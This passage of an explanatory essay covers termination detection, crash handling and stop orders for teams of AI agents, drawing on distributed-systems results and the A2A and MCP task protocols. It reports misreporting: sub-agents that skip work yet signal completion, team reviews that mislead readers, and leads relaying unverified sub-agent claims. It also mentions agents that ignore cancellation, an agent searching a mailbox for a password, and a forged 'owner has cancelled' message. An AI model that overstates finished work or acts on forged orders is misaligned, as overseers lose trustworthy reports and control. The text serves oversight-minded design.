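Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980, for networks of ordinary computer processes. Misra and Chandy (1982), in *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes*, describe its two main assumptions. Each process can tell whether it is idle, and an idle process sends nothing until it receives a message. Each process also counts the messages it has sent that the recipients haven't acknowledged. The algorithm has four rules:

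1. A process that isn't part of the job joins it on receiving a message. It records the sender as its parent and delays the acknowledgement.
2. A process that is already part of the job acknowledges any further message at once, but still has to do the work.
3. When a process is idle and has no unacknowledged messages, it acknowledges its parent's message and leaves the job. A new message can bring it back, perhaps under a different parent.
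4. When the lead is idle and has no unacknowledged messages, the job is over.

In the migration, the counts of unacknowledged messages might change like this:

| Step | Lead | Converter | Tester | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lead gives the converter and the tester their jobs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The converter gives the billing agent its modules | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The tester reports a fault to the billing agent, which acknowledges at once | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
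| 4. The tester runs out of work and acknowledges the lead | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. The converter finishes its own modules and waits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. The billing agent asks the tester to check a fix | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. The tester finishes and acknowledges the billing agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. The billing agent finishes and acknowledges the converter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. The converter acknowledges the lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

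At step 5, the converter and the tester are both idle, but the lead can't end the job because the converter hasn't acknowledged the lead's message. The tester could safely leave at step 4, before the billing agent had dealt with the fault, because the billing agent can't acknowledge the converter's message until finishing all its own work.

The team exchanged five messages and five acknowledgements. The algorithm requires at most one acknowledgement per message, which adds very little overhead compared with running a model.

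### What an idle team has achieved

When the lead's count reaches zero, no agent is working and no message that could restart one is in transit. The work may still be wrong. An AI agent is idle when its model stops calling tools, so a sub-agent that skipped half its files sends its parent the same acknowledgment as one that read them all.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegation helps with this. They ran six models another 1,200 times on their file reviews, requiring sub-agents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Teams covered more of the material, but a large majority of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader. The researchers counted a file as read if any member of the team had read it, so these reviews weren't judged incomplete just because the sub-agents' work went uncredited. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5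 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A lead agent therefore needs a way to check each part of the work before it reports on the whole.

An idle team may be stuck rather than finished. If the converter is waiting for test results and the tester is waiting for code, both are idle. Misra and Chandy adapted the algorithm to systems where a sender must wait until the recipient is ready. Their version detects that every process is blocked, which can mean that the team has finished or that its members are waiting for one another. Before reporting success, the lead should check whether anyone is still expecting an answer.

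The assumption that idle processes stay idle can fail too. A sub-agent that has scheduled a test for 4 a.m. will start again without receiving a message. It should cancel the test or wait for it to finish before acknowledging its parent.

### When a sub-agent crashes

If the billing agent crashes at step 5, it never acknowledges the converter, so the converter never acknowledges the lead, and the lead waits forever. Waiting is safer than falsely reporting success, but it leaves the owner with little they can use in the morning.

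The lead can stop waiting for agents that have crashed, but it has to know which ones they are. According to *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026), this generally requires a perfect failure detector, which eventually notices every crash and never mistakes a working process for a crashed one. Engineers can build one if they know the longest time that a message or a step of processing can take. That is difficult with AI agents, because one that has been silent for 20 minutes may have crashed or may be running a slow test. If the lead wrongly assumes that the agent has crashed, it may declare the task finished while the agent is still editing the code.

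Fokkink and colleagues' algorithm uses a token that travels around a ring of processes. Only an idle process may pass it on, and the token keeps count of messages sent minus messages received. If a process crashes, the process before it in the ring sends a replacement token, and the others discard the counts that involve the crashed process. This works for any number of crashes, but the token gets bigger as the number of processes grows. The researchers found a subtle bug in their earlier published version when they checked the design exhaustively by computer. Developers should probably use a proven algorithm rather than let a lead agent improvise one.

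Termination is even harder to detect when crashed processes can restart. *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2006) shows that a detector must then either announce the end and risk being wrong, or wait for a process that may never return. The paper proves that solving the problem in general requires a failure detector that can predict the future. *Safe termination detection in an asynchronous distributed system* (Mittal, Phaneesh and Freiling, 2009) identifies two conditions under which a safe solution exists.

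Many AI agents can resume a session after a crash, so they face this dilemma. A harness can avoid it by treating every crash as permanent. The harness revokes the crashed agent's password, does not resume its session, and gives any unfinished work to a new agent.

### Telling the others before giving up

A sub-agent may learn something that changes the job for everyone. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extends the theory of persistent goals from one agent to a team. It starts with two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead until B knows the way home. If each of them has only a private intention to do their part, A may realize that they don't know where B lives, give up, and speed away. Or B may pull over with engine trouble, and A may assume that B now knows the way.

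Their solution is the joint persistent goal. For two agents, a goal p and a reason q, it comes to this:

JPG(p, q) ≡ MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) UNTIL (MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q))]

MB means mutual belief, in which both agents believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on. MG(p) means they mutually believe that both have p as a goal. WMG(p) means they mutually believe that both have p as a weak goal. An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has concluded that p is true or impossible and is trying to make that conclusion a mutual belief.

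So if the billing agent discovers that the new library can't support billing, it has to give up the goal, but it stays committed to telling the others. The converter can reasonably keep working because it can count on somebody telling it if the job becomes impossible. If every agent quit as soon as it suspected that another had, misunderstandings would break up the team.

The definition is weaker when the goal has become pointless. Suppose the tester searches the owner's mailbox for a password and finds the cancellation, which makes q false. The team may drop the goal once its members mutually believe that q is false, but the definition doesn't require the tester to tell them. It even requires the tester to keep the goal until they know. Designers should add a rule that an agent that sees a cancellation pauses its own work and tells the lead at once.

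Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. They mention in a footnote that agents could get around this assumption by building an expiry date into q. A team with an unreliable connection needs something like that.

### The coordinated attack problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes a well-known puzzle about two generals on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless certain that the other will too.

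General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. If A replies to confirm that it did, A doesn't know whether that reply arrived.

No number of replies is enough. If some plan did work, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages with which it leads to an attack.

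1. That number can't be zero, because without any message B wouldn't know about the attack.
2. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if the enemy had captured the messenger.
3. The plan guarantees that the generals attack together, so the other general must also attack without that message.
4. The attack would therefore have gone ahead with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number.

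The generals need common knowledge, which means that both know about the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this chain. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can always get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. The same is true if every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

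In practice, people accept some risk. Suppose each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, independently of the others. If A sends three and attacks regardless, the chance that A attacks alone is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

This result doesn't apply to the Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm, because only the lead has to learn that everyone is idle. The sub-agents don't need to know that the lead knows. But every acknowledgement must eventually arrive, and if one is lost, the lead keeps waiting.

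Most stop orders don't require common knowledge either, since it does little harm if the tester stops a minute after the converter. The generals' problem arises when agents have to act together. For example, one agent may have to connect the company's website to the new database while another switches off the old one. If only the second agent acts, the site fails. A designer can often avoid the problem by giving both steps to one agent, or by leaving the old database on for another day.

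### Why a fixed hour helps

Halpern and Moses point out an exception that doesn't depend on messages. If everyone can see the same clock, then at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock. Agents told at the start to stop at 6 a.m. can therefore all stop then, even if the network fails at midnight. A time set in advance also let armies on the Western Front stop fighting at the same moment in 1918.

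The clocks needn't agree perfectly. Suppose the network guarantees delivery within two minutes and no two clocks differ by more than one minute. If the lead sends a message at 3:00 by its own clock, it will arrive by 3:03 on the recipient's. If both act on it when their own clocks show 3:03, they will act within a minute of each other.

If message delivery isn't guaranteed, each agent's original instructions have to include the stopping time, because an agent that never receives the message "stop at six" won't stop then. A time set in advance also can't reflect later decisions, so if the owner cancels the task at 3 a.m. and the network is down, the agents will work for another three hours.

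### Task states in agent protocols

Agents from different companies need a common vocabulary for reporting progress, and two widely used standards provide one. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data, and its 28 July 2026 version has an official extension for long-running tasks.

| | A2A | MCP Tasks |
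|---|---|---|
| Under way | submitted, working | working |
| Waiting for the client | input-required | input_required |
| Ended | completed, failed, canceled, rejected | completed, failed, cancelled |
| Who reports the state | The agent doing the task | The server doing the task |
| Request to cancel | Some agents may not support it | The server must acknowledge it but needn't stop |

In both protocols, "completed" is a claim by the side doing the work that the work is finished. The client often can't see much more than this claim. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can collaborate without sharing their thoughts, plans or tools.

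Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* applies the state "completed" to any tool call that returned a result, even if that result is an error from the tool. It uses "failed" only for errors in the protocol itself. If a lead asks a server to convert the database and the conversion tool returns an error, the task's state is "completed", and a lead that reads only the state would report success.

A request to cancel a task can fail under both A2A and MCP. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that after cancelling an A2A task, the client should expect no more updates "if supported". Under MCP, the server decides whether and when to stop. Its acknowledgement confirms only that the request arrived, so the task may still be shown as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". In the Dijkstra–Scholten algorithm, by contrast, a process leaving the job sends its parent an acknowledgement, which means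 that the process is idle and every message it sent has been acknowledged.

MCP also lets the client delete its records of a task as soon as it asks to cancel it, without checking what happened. That is convenient for a weather lookup but risky for a database migration. A careful lead agent would keep checking the task's state until the task has ended.

Each MCP task can also have a time limit, but the limit isn't a lease. When the time runs out, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but it doesn't have to stop the work.

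Forgotten tasks have become harder to find. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains that the experimental version of November 2025 had a command for listing tasks. The new version drops it because the protocol no longer keeps sessions that would show which client may see which tasks. A lead agent that crashes before saving its task numbers therefore can't ask the server what it left running, which is why the specification recommends saving them.

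### Passing a stop order down

Suppose the owner cancels the migration at step 6 of the earlier example. The lead is waiting for the converter, the converter for the billing agent, and the billing agent for the tester. The stop order can travel down the same chain. Each agent first stops creating sub-agents and assigning work, then passes the order to every agent whose acknowledgement it is waiting for. It brings its own work to a safe state and acknowledges the order only after every agent below it has acknowledged. When the lead has received all its acknowledgements, it can tell the owner that the team has stopped.

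A late message can restart an agent that has already stopped. For example, if the tester stops just before a request from the billing agent arrives, the request could start it again. The order to stop should therefore include the job's number, and an agent that has received the order should refuse any further work with that number.

The harness also has to show that the order is genuine. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an order from the lead has a user's authority if the harness delivers it as a user message, but by default it has no authority if it arrives as tool output. A sub-agent's report usually reaches the lead as tool output, so if a sub-agent writes "the owner has cancelled, everybody stop", the lead should treat the message as evidence to check rather than as an order.

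If an agent in the middle of the chain crashes, it can't pass the order on. For example, if the converter crashes, the order never reaches the billing agent or the tester. The harness should therefore keep its own list of every agent in the job and be able to end them all directly.

Time limits are a further safeguard if each layer's limit falls before the one above it. If the lead has to finish by 6:00 and needs 15 minutes to combine the results, the converter and the tester should stop by 5:45. If the converter also needs 15 minutes, the billing agent should stop by 5:30. The rest of the scope that the Model Spec requires an agent to agree on with its user should also apply to its sub-agents. For example, if the lead may not touch the live database, it shouldn't be able to start a sub-agent that can.

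An agent run by another company is harder to stop, because the owner's harness can't end its process and the company may ignore a request to cancel. The owner can still cut off the agent's access to the code and the database. The lead has to give each outside agent its own password from the start, so that the owner can revoke one without locking out the rest of the team.
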